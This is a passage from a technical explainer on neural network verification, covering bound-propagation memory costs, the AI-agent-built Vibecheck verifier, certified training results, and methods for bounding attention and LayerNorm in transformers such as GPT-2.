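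In a network with ten layers of 10,000 neurons, the weights take up 4 gigabytes in single precision and the slopes take up to 18. Together they could use 22 of the 24 gigabytes on the competition's card. If branch and bound processes 20 cases at once, with a separate set of slopes for each, the slopes could take 360 gigabytes. With a hundred layers, one set of slopes would be about 50 times as large as the weights.

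Splitting the data across more GPUs reduces how much each one stores but doesn't change how the total grows with depth. A program can store less by sharing slopes between neurons or by optimising only the final bound, but this generally makes the bounds looser.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck, the program that came second in 2026, was largely the work of an AI coding agent. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Bak has long experience in the field and is one of the competition's organisers. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the main track, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT, in third place, with 1,813.6. Several research groups have developed α,β-CROWN over years. It received one penalty for a wrong answer, and Vibecheck received none.

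Two months of work with an agent were therefore enough for Vibecheck to nearly match the best verifier, α,β-CROWN. Both programs proved 139 properties on TinyImageNet. Vibecheck proved 125 on CIFAR-100 and 111 on the vision transformers, compared with 127 and 123 for α,β-CROWN. It also solved one of the three slow VGG16 problems, in 1,059 seconds compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,102. Because the two programs were written separately, their similar limits probably come more from their shared methods and the time allowed than from the quality of the code.

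Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, optimised slopes and branch and bound, although its authors think their version of branch and bound may be new. Better code of this kind changes the constant in the running time. If it made every computation 1,000 times faster, CROWN could handle networks 10 times wider or about 32 times deeper in the same time, because its running time grows with the cube of the width and the square of the depth. In the worst case, branch and bound could handle about ten more unstable neurons, because each one can double the running time and 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

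A new method would have to reduce the looseness each layer adds or the number of cases each unstable neuron creates to change the growth rate itself. AI agents may help find such a method because they make building and testing ideas much faster. Vibecheck is evidence about engineering and doesn't settle whether they can help with this.

### The gap to frontier models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Outside the competition, researchers have also applied bound propagation to GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

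These ratios are a poor guide to how hard verification would be. About 124 million of VGG16's 138 million parameters are in its last three layers. The lattice network with 67 million parameters combines only 64 linear functions, and most of its weights are zero. In 2024 Csendes considered a language model of 110 million parameters out of reach, although the larger VGG16 had been a competition benchmark for two years. Even when two networks compute the same function, one can be harder to verify than the other. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, which makes properties harder to prove but leaves the outputs unchanged.

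Computing time for a single bound may not be the main obstacle either. A fully connected ReLU network with 100 layers of 100,000 neurons would have a trillion parameters. By the earlier formula, one full CROWN computation would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, or about six days at 10¹³ per second, a realistic speed for one graphics card. Storing the slopes for α-CROWN would be a bigger problem, because they could take up to 200 terabytes for a single case.

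The bounds would also have to be tight enough to prove something. The earlier rough estimate for random weights implies that slack in layers of 100,000 neurons starts to grow from layer to layer once only 2.4% of the neurons are unstable. In this network, it could grow over a hundred layers.

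## Can a network be trained so that its bounds stay tight?

Training can keep a network's bounds tight enough to prove useful properties, but the published successes are on small networks and usually come with a loss of accuracy. This method, called certified training, resembles completing the square in x(1 − x), which gave interval arithmetic a formula it could bound exactly. But certified training changes the network's weights, so it can also change the function being computed, which completing the square does not.

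### Training on the worst case

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the margins are large. If m₁, m₂, … are the margins between the correct label and each rival, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Certified training replaces each margin in the loss with its guaranteed lower limit over the perturbation box, which gives an upper bound on the loss at every image in the box. In the earlier stop-sign example, the smallest margin was +1 and the computed limit was −3. With a single rival label, the true worst-case loss is 0.31 and the bound is 3.05. Training can lower the bound by making the network more robust or by making its margins easier to bound.

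Training would work poorly if it started with the full radius. IBP's radii grow by a large factor at each layer of a network with random weights, so the loss would mostly reflect how loose the bounds are. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased the radius gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data, while shifting emphasis from the ordinary loss to the bound. Later work shortened this schedule by starting from smaller weights, which keep the bounds from exploding early in training.

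### Combining bounds with attacks

Pure IBP training penalises a network for looseness as well as for real weaknesses. Adversarial training errs the other way, because the worst image an attack finds may not be the worst in the box. Most recent methods combine the two. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α · (loss from IBP) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack).

In the stop-sign example, if the attack finds the worst image, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.34. Another method, SABR, runs IBP on a smaller box around the image the attack found. Neither loss is a guaranteed upper bound, but this doesn't affect the final proofs, because a verifier checks the trained network over the full original box.

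Two methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the new network so that its label probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the original images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) instead trains it to match the values that enter the teacher's last layer. When Melis and colleagues lowered α from 0.05 to 0.0005, accuracy and resistance to attacks improved, while the share of images with a proof rose at first and then fell sharply.

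### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't give better results. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same digit classifier with several relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. At ε = 0.3, IBP certified 86.8% of test images, CROWN-IBP 75.4% and CROWN 70.2%. IBP also did best in nearly all their other tests, which covered four datasets.

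They prove that a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well as a looser one if training always found the best weights. The problem must therefore lie in the search for those weights, and they identify two obstacles to it.

The first is discontinuity. Consider the network

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1,

with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable constant w. For any w up to 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN finds it too while w is zero or negative, because its lower line then has slope 0. Once w is positive, the slope switches to 1 and the lower limit becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, and the gradient just before the drop gives no warning of it.

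The second obstacle, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity, is how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. CROWN's bounds contain ratios such as u/(u − l), which compound from layer to layer into ratios of high-degree polynomials. For five linear layers of 100 neurons, their formula gives a degree of up to 5 billion in the worst case. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

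The explanation fits their results, although the relaxations differ in too many ways to isolate either cause. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* tests it more directly by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns sudden drops into slopes. On a small photo classifier at ε = 2/255, this raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 36.7% to 39.0% and lowered IBP's from 37.7% to 34.1%, so the tighter method did better. At 8/255, ordinary IBP training was still the best, at 25.7% compared with 22.2% for smoothed DeepPoly.

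Tighter bounds can also give better results without smoothing. On a somewhat larger network at 2/255, the same paper reports 53.2% for plain DeepPoly training and 45.4% for IBP. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that, with careful tuning, CROWN-IBP reached 60.9% on the field's standard network, compared with 56.0% for IBP. The best settings at 2/255 kept more of the CROWN-IBP bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 switched almost entirely to IBP. The advantage of loose bounds therefore seems to depend on the size of the region. But tighter bounds take more computation, and DeepPoly training is still impractical on the standard network, which has seven layers and about 17 million parameters.

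### How accurate are the resulting networks?

The table compares adversarial training with the two teacher-based methods. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, TinyImageNet has 200, and the last row uses the ImageNet photo collection with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The first three rows come from Melis and colleagues and the last from De Palma. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training: correct | Withstood attack | Certified training: correct | Withstood attack | Proved robust |
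|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.3 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 18.4 | 14.1 |

Verifiers can prove little about most of the adversarially trained networks. On the first 500 test images of each dataset, with up to ten minutes per image, De Palma proved robustness for 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and none on ImageNet, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. Ordinary training, which ignores attacks, gives much higher accuracy. Good CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than 95% of images correctly, though usually with larger architectures.

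After certified training, loose bounds are no longer the main obstacle to proofs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the share of images the verifier proved robust was 0.9 percentage points below the share that withstood attack, so a perfect verifier could add no more than that. Most of the loss in accuracy now comes from the network itself, which labels far fewer images correctly than its teacher does.

Higher certified accuracies have been reported in two of these settings. Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.7% on TinyImageNet with MTL-IBP, at an accuracy of 39.8%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, an older network, has a certified accuracy of 40.4%. Its architecture ensures that changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε, so a prediction with a margin above 2ε cannot change.

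### The 2026 re-evaluation

Every method can trade accuracy for certified accuracy, but researchers usually report only one result per method. Kaulen and colleagues searched automatically for the best combinations of the two, using 300 training runs for each method and setting. Many older methods did better than their published results. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, for example, a tuned CROWN-IBP network labelled 76.8% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 71.5% and 54.0% in the original publication.

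Better tuning makes the progress of recent years look smaller, especially at large radii. An IBP network from 2021 reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best ReLU result in the table above, from five years later, is less than one percentage point higher.

The published figures are probably also too high, because researchers commonly choose their training settings by looking at results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this too in their main experiments, to keep the results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on the test images at 2/255.

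### Larger networks and datasets

Enlarging small networks raises their certified accuracy. With MTL-IBP at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, widening a network from 281,000 to 1.25 million parameters without adding layers raises certified accuracy from 53.8% to 56.4%, and a network with 17 million parameters reaches about 64%. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy rises from 18.1% with 1.2 million parameters to 27.7% with 17 million. The networks with 17 million parameters are also deeper, so these results don't show how much of their gain comes from width and how much from depth.

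The benefits of making networks even larger are less clear. Kaulen and colleagues compared networks with five, seven and nine layers and found that a wide seven-layer network gave very good results overall. Some smaller networks were still among the best, although a time limit of 300 seconds per proof may have favoured them.

The ImageNet result uses reduced images and the same seven-layer architecture, so the network is far from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Certified training has also been applied to language on a small scale. The 2020 paper that introduced auto_LiRPA used it to train sentiment classifiers, including a small transformer, to withstand synonym substitutions. All of the 2026 studies above train image classifiers, so they provide no direct evidence about large language models.

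### Networks built from monotone parts

Instead of encouraging tight bounds through the loss, one can build them into the architecture. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, write a network as the difference of two parts, g(x) − h(x). Neither part can decrease when an input increases, because all weights are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease. If every input lies between its lower limit in a and its upper limit in b, the output lies in

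[g(a) − h(b), g(b) − h(a)].

Computing this takes only two ordinary runs of the network. IBP would give exactly the same interval, because it loosens bounds by ignoring cancellation, and non-negative weights allow no cancellation within each part.

The subtraction at the end can still loosen the bounds. On [0, 2], the function 1 − |x − 1| rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Writing it as x − 2·max(x − 1, 0) gives [−2, 2], while writing it as min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1], the narrowest interval any such difference can give. For a function of one input, the interval is at least as wide as the sum of the function's rises and falls. A function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back 100 times would get an interval at least 200 wide. The method suits functions that rarely change direction within the input region.

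Fingerhut and colleagues compared these networks with ordinary networks that they bounded with zonotopes. Both kinds learned the same wavy function of one input. The table gives the width of the enclosure divided by the width of the range found by sampling, for an input radius of 0.05.

| Layers | Ordinary network, zonotopes | Mixed-monotone network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 5.92 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.47 |
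| 4 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.38 | 1.19 |

Zonotopes gave tighter bounds up to four layers, and the mixed-monotone networks gave tighter bounds from six. The mixed-monotone design also did better as the number of inputs grew. With 20 inputs and a radius of 0.5, its enclosure was 1.07 times the sampled range, against 1.77 for zonotopes. With 100 inputs, the ratios were 1.17 and 360, but the ordinary networks fitted the data poorly in that test. According to the paper's appendix, such cases should not be used to compare methods.

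In a third test, the networks predicted the levels of two connected water tanks, and each step's output interval became the next step's input. The mixed-monotone enclosure stayed close to the sampled range, while the zonotope enclosure of an eight-layer ordinary network diverged. This test favours the mixed-monotone network because, with a constant inflow, more water in either tank never leads to a lower level later.

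α-CROWN gave even tighter bounds on the mixed-monotone networks. With eight layers, it exceeded the sampled range by 0.2%, compared with 5% for the two-run method, but took about 20,000 times as long. The paper describes the loss of prediction accuracy as negligible, and in absolute terms it is small. With four layers, however, the share of variation that the network failed to explain rose from 0.02% to about 1%. The experiments cover only small regression problems, so they don't show whether the design could work for image classification or language.

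### Does tightness cost capability?

To represent fine distinctions, a network may need large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. These contributions make its bounds loose, so IBP training discourages them. Mao and colleagues showed that exact IBP bounds leave very few weight signs free to vary. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* likewise attributes the low accuracy of IBP-trained networks to a severe limit on their effective capacity. In the mixed-monotone experiments, a small penalty on the width of the enclosure made the bounds almost exact with no loss of accuracy. A larger penalty could then narrow them further only by flattening the function, which reduced accuracy.

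Some of the lost accuracy comes from training the network to be robust, whether or not anyone proves that it is. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training alone reduces accuracy to 73.6%. Certified training reduces it further to 53.7%, and only this additional drop is due to making the robustness provable.

Better training has also recovered some accuracy without giving up proofs. At a radius of 2/255, plain IBP training reached 67.5% accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy in an earlier benchmark, while the method of Melis and colleagues reached 79.2% and 65.1%, so much of the earlier loss was avoidable. The gains at 8/255 have been much smaller, and De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there. SortNet's better result at that radius suggests that the loss of accuracy depends partly on the architecture.

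Jovanović and colleagues point to the approximation theorem by Baader and co-authors, which shows that tight IBP bounds are compatible with capability in principle. But the theorem puts no limit on the size of the network, so it does little to address concerns about efficiency.

De Palma's results suggest that certified training loses more accuracy on harder data, even when the radius is no larger. With the same method and architecture, certified accuracy was 88% of the teacher's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 81% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and 56% on reduced ImageNet at 1/255. A seven-layer network may be too small for 1,000 classes, and testing this would require certified training on much larger networks.

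## What happens to the bounds in a transformer?

Language models are transformers, which use three operations that an ordinary ReLU network lacks. They multiply uncertain quantities by each other, convert scores into weights that must add up to one, and divide by a number that depends on the input. Each operation can widen the bounds in a new way. Work published in 2026 bounds a single attention head of GPT-2 quite tightly on very small input regions, but the results for several layers rely partly on sampling.

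### How attention works

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head lets a token collect information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. When the head updates one token, it uses that token's query and gives every token j the score

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √dₖ,

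where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights,

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)),

which are positive and add up to one. The head's output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) writes all of this as softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V.

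GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, residual connections and layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each token's vector to a standard size.

Most transformer verifiers perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the input, because words are discrete and there is no obvious box of sentences around a given sentence. They try to prove that the output stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by at most ε.

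### Products of two uncertain quantities

A linear layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but a score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. Suppose one entry of the query is q₀ + rε₁ and the matching entry of the key is k₀ + rε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ lie in [−1, 1]. Their product is

q₀k₀ + r(k₀ε₁ + q₀ε₂) + r²ε₁ε₂.

A linear method can track everything except the last term, for which it has to allow any value from −r² to r². Each score in GPT-2 adds up 64 such products. A program that relaxes them one at a time allows the last terms to total anything from −64r² to 64r², even if most of them would cancel.

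*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that IBP gave tighter bounds on GPT-2's scores than CROWN, the reverse of their usual ranking. (This is a different Zhang from the first author of CROWN.) The paper's version of IBP merges the query and key matrices before taking absolute values, so the 64 products can cancel, while CROWN relaxes each product separately. CROWN did better on toy models with only 8 numbers per token, where there was little to cancel.

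Separate score intervals also lose the fact that all the scores depend on the same query. Suppose q lies in [1, 3] and two tokens have the fixed keys 2 and 1. Their scores lie in [2, 6] and [1, 3], which overlap, so we can't tell from the intervals which score is higher. But the first score minus the second is q, which is at least 1, so the first is always higher.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that attention is hard to bound because of these products, and that the softmax by itself is easy to bound. Finding a head's largest possible output is NP-hard even with only two tokens if both vary within boxes, because their score can encode the maximum cut problem. If the score can vary over a range whose width is between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate this maximum to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP.

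The problem is easy if the query is fixed. Let sⱼ be token j's attention score and hⱼ the part of its value that matters to the property. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of the terms e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) is positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately. On GPT-2 small, Ataei's program found the exact worst case for a head in a median of 0.13 seconds.

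### Weights that must add up to one

If three tokens have scores between 0 and ln 2, the exponentials of those scores lie between 1 and 2. A token's weight is smallest when its own exponential is 1 and the other two are 2, which makes it 1/5. It is largest when its own exponential is 2 and the other two are 1, which makes it 2/4. Each weight therefore lies in [0.2, 0.5].

Suppose the three values are 10, 11 and 12, and each weight lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A box of weights allows all three to be 0.5, although they would then add up to 1.5. Multiplying the intervals gives an output between 0.2 × 33 = 6.6 and 0.5 × 33 = 16.5, but a weighted average of 10, 11 and 12 can't lie outside [10, 12]. If the program requires the weights to add up to 1, the largest output puts 0.5 on the 12, 0.3 on the 11 and 0.2 on the 10, which gives 11.3. The smallest is 10.7 by symmetry, so the width of the interval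 falls from 9.9 to 0.6.

The box's excess width also depends on how far the values are from zero. Adding 100 to every value widens the box's interval by another 90, while the interval computed with the sum constraint moves up by 100 without widening.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues illustrate the constraint with three weights that lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4], where the aim is to prove that the first is larger than the second. The intervals alone allow both to be 0.5, so the proof fails. But the weights must sum to 1, and the lower limits already do, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is larger by 0.2. The example is artificial, because none of the upper limits is attainable. Limits that come from score intervals, like [0.2, 0.5] above, are always attainable, and then the constraint can't help to compare two weights, because the remaining weights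 can always bring the total to 1. The constraint does help to bound weighted sums, such as the head's output.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the earliest transformer verifier, which extended linear bounds to attention and got significantly tighter results than interval bound propagation (IBP) on sentiment classifiers. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a 2021 successor by Bonaert and co-authors that used zonotopes, added a constraint on the softmax sum, and reduced the number of error terms to save time.

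Even the interval [10.7, 11.3] is slightly too wide. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) showed how to compute the exact limits from any set of score intervals. Raising a token's score pulls the average towards that token's value. The output is therefore largest when tokens with values above the average have their highest possible scores and tokens with values below it have their lowest. Once the program has sorted n tokens by value, it needs to check only n + 1 combinations instead of 2ⁿ. In the example, the maximum comes from raising only the score of the token with value 12, which gives (2·12 + 11 + 10)/4 = 11.25. The exact range is [10.75, 11.25].

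Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this inside a CROWN-style verifier on small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones. At ε = 0.03, with each image cut into 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images that the verifier could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and ε = 0.02, it rose from 3.3% to 12.9%. For a full block with a feed-forward network, certified accuracy on pictures of clothing rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02, while ordinary accuracy was 70.8%. All these models have a single block and no LayerNorm.

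Vertex-Softmax gives the tightest bound possible from the score intervals alone. Yet in a test on synthetic attention rows at ε = 0.02, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens and none with 32 or more. A tighter bound has to use information that is lost when each score is bounded separately.

### Bounding scores and values together

A token's score and its value depend on the same vector, and a method that bounds them separately discards this dependence. It combines the highest score with the highest value, even though a change that raises the score may lower the value. Ataei's certificate avoids this with a semidefinite relaxation, which keeps the token changes, the attention weights and the products between them in one matrix. The relaxation represents one side of the exponential exactly and bounds the other with a straight line.

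Ataei proves that the excess shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so the certificate has order 2 in Neumaier's sense. The output moves roughly in proportion to the perturbation, so the excess as a share of that movement should shrink roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size. The table shows how far the upper limit exceeds the largest output that a search found, divided by the full range over which the output moves. Each entry is the median over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and five prompts. Every token that the head reads may change by the stated percentage of its vector's length.

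| Change | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The new certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons. When the query could vary, it took a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with less than a second for α-CROWN.

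The regions in the table are small because GPT-2's attention is very sensitive. At a change of 1%, the upper and lower limits on a head's most uncertain attention weight typically differ by a factor of about 14. According to Ataei, the second-order theory applies only to changes below about 0.4%.

These results also concern one head at a time, with the perturbation applied directly to the head's input vectors. To handle perturbations of the original text, a verifier has to propagate the set of perturbed inputs through all the earlier layers. To estimate what this involves, Ataei took whole GPT-2 layers, subtracted their best linear approximation at the original input, and bounded the nonlinear remainder with CROWN. A method that relaxes one operation at a time adds up a separate worst case for each operation, and the theory predicts how loose this must make its bounds. The median prediction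 was a factor of 140, and CROWN's bounds were somewhat looser still at small radii. This looseness affects only the nonlinear part, which is tiny for small regions but grows with the square of their size.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

LayerNorm takes a vector x with d entries, subtracts the mean μ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned gain γₖ and shift βₖ to each entry:

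zₖ = (xₖ − μ)/σ, yₖ = γₖzₖ + βₖ.

Interval arithmetic bounds the numerator and σ separately. If the lower limit on σ is close to zero, the quotient can be enormous, although a small σ in fact means that all the numerators are small as well. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that IBP gave widths of around 10¹⁵ in the first layer of BERT-tiny, a language model with 4.4 million parameters. (The competition's vision transformers avoid the problem by replacing this step.)

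The bound on the variance alone can be much too loose. If x can be anywhere in a ball, bounding each entry separately encloses the ball in a box. Ataei calculates that this overestimates the second-order part of the variance by a factor of d − 1, which is 767 for GPT-2 small.

A simple identity limits the damage. After the division, the entries zₖ add up to zero and their squares add up to d. If one entry is zₖ, the other d − 1 entries must add up to −zₖ, so their squares add up to at least zₖ²/(d − 1). Therefore

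zₖ² + zₖ²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives |zₖ| ≤ √(d − 1).

After LayerNorm applies its gain, the interval for each entry is at most 2|γₖ|√(d − 1) wide, however wide the intervals were in earlier layers. Widths measured just after a LayerNorm therefore stop growing with depth.

But this interval contains every output that LayerNorm could produce for any input, so a bound this wide gives no information about which sentence the model was reading. For d = 768 and a gain of 1, the interval runs from −27.7 to 27.7, while the squares of the actual entries average 1.

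The next table, from Zhang, Huang and colleagues, shows the average width of the output bounds for a toy transformer with two layers and eight numbers per token. All rows except the first use polynomial zonotopes.

| Constraints used | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 63.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 76.6 |
| None | 1.10 | 11.5 | 197 | 4,481 |
| Softmax sum | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
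| LayerNorm | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

On the larger regions, the LayerNorm constraint keeps the bounds from blowing up, but their widths barely change with ε, as expected near saturation. This is clearer in a model with 128 numbers per token, whose bounds were about 233 wide at ε = 0.01 and 234 at ε = 0.1. These bounds therefore probably reflect LayerNorm's limit more than the input.

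### Through the layers of GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues use constrained polynomial zonotopes, which are polynomial zonotopes whose error terms must satisfy a set of equations. The polynomials keep products such as ε₁ε₂, so the attention scores are exact unless a LayerNorm comes before them. The equations can express the fact that softmax outputs sum to 1.

In a transformer, the bounds mostly certify properties of the attention inside the model instead of its final output. One such property is top-1 stability, which means that the same token receives the largest attention weight for every perturbation in the region. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the program only has to prove that one score always exceeds the others. The shared query cancels when the program subtracts one score from another, as in the earlier example.

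Passing these sets from layer to layer worked badly. On a toy transformer with four layers, numbered from 0, the share of certified cases at ε = 0.005 fell to 12.5% in layer 2 and to zero in layer 3. On GPT-2 small it was already zero in layer 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues blame accumulated wrapping. They therefore treat all the layers before the one of interest as a single function f and linearise it at the original input x₀:

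f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + remainder,

where the matrix J contains the slope of every output with respect to every input. All tokens share the same error terms δ, so later subtractions can cancel them. To save work, the program keeps the 128 most important columns of J out of 6,144 for GPT-2 small and adds the effect of the others to the remainder.

The table shows the share of cases in which each method certified top-1 stability. "Withstood attack" is the share in which neither random samples nor a targeted search found a counterexample, so no sound method can certify a larger share.

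| Model and layer | ε | New method | Withstood attack | IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
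| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

On GPT-2 small, the new method certified 97% of the cases that withstood attack in layer 0, 61% in layer 1 and 43% in layer 2. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), it took about 2,700 seconds per input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the columns of J that they discard, and consider it an engineering problem. They tested only five inputs for layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 small, one for layer 2 and three for GPT-2 medium, all eight tokens long.

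IBP and CROWN also had an advantage in the BERT-tiny test, and presumably in the GPT-2 tests beyond layer 0, because they started from the same linearised set as the new method and had to bound only the attention in the final layer. If IBP had started from the input, its bounds would have been useless after the first LayerNorm.

### A sampled remainder is not an enclosure

Zhang, Huang and colleagues estimate their remainder, whereas a Taylor model encloses it. Their program computes the slopes at 30 perturbed inputs, takes the largest change, adds an allowance for variation between the samples and multiplies the result by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. If the slopes change by more than this at an unsampled input, the set may not contain all the true outputs. The paper states that "all certified results are sound", but by the standards of validated numerics its results beyond layer 0 are estimates.

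The safety factor failed at 1.5 in a test of GPT-2's next-token predictions, where attacks overturned two certified cases. Zhang, Huang and colleagues then raised it to 2, and their attacks overturned no more certified cases. The change reduced the share of predictions certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%, while 90% withstood attack.

They also give a remainder bound that needs no sampling, which they compute by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. On the four-layer toy model at ε = 0.005, the guaranteed remainder was 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three, growing roughly tenfold per layer. LayerNorm keeps the entries in this model below 2.7 before the gain, so a remainder of 125 is vacuous. The sampled estimate after three layers was 0.061, about 2,000 times smaller. An estimate can be far below a loose upper bound and still be below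 the true value, so this difference doesn't show that sampling is safe, although Zhang, Huang and colleagues treat it as evidence that it is.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Every correctly certified case must withstand every attack, so the certified share can't exceed the share that withstood attack. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small at ε = 0.005, the new method certified in 85.4% of cases that a chosen set of tokens keeps at least a given share of the attention, but only 44.8% withstood attack. In layer 3 of the toy model, it certified top-1 stability in 85% of cases, but only 80% withstood attack. There is therefore an error in the bounds, the attacks or the tables. Sampling can't explain the GPT-2 discrepancy, because the method doesn't need the sampled remainder in the first layer.

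Ataei handled a similar risk differently. In preliminary tests, the optimisation program reported a bound that was below a possible output in 230 of 60,154 cases. Ataei therefore uses the program's answer only as a starting point for computing a separate bound, which holds however inaccurate that answer is. The technique follows earlier work by Jansson, Neumaier and others on checking the results of optimisation programs.

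*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) covers much larger models, including one with 3 billion parameters, but uses "certificate" in a weaker sense. Andric copies the weights of a transformer's layers into a separate, simpler implementation and measures how closely it reproduces the original on recorded prompts. In the main test on GPT-2 small, which used two prompts, the average error was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Anyone can rerun the measurement, but as Andric says, it is not a bound over all inputs.

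Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about how such errors combine. If layer i has an error of at most εᵢ on every input, and layer j can stretch differences by a factor of at most Lⱼ, the total error is at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the factors Lⱼ of all later layers. The measurements do not show that these conditions hold for all inputs. Even if they did, the bound could grow quickly with depth. If every layer had a factor of 10, the bound for a 12-layer model would multiply the first layer's error by 10¹¹.

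### A ball around a word contains no other word

The regions in these experiments are much smaller than the distance from one word's embedding to another's. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured the distance from each of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any single entry. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. A region with ε = 0.002 therefore reaches a fifteenth of the way to the nearest neighbour for the closest pair of tokens, and about a fiftieth of the way for a typical token.

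A proof for such a region covers attacks that alter the embeddings directly, but it doesn't cover replacing even one word. The two kinds of change are hard to compare, because the region allows all the tokens to move at once, while replacing a word moves one token a long way.

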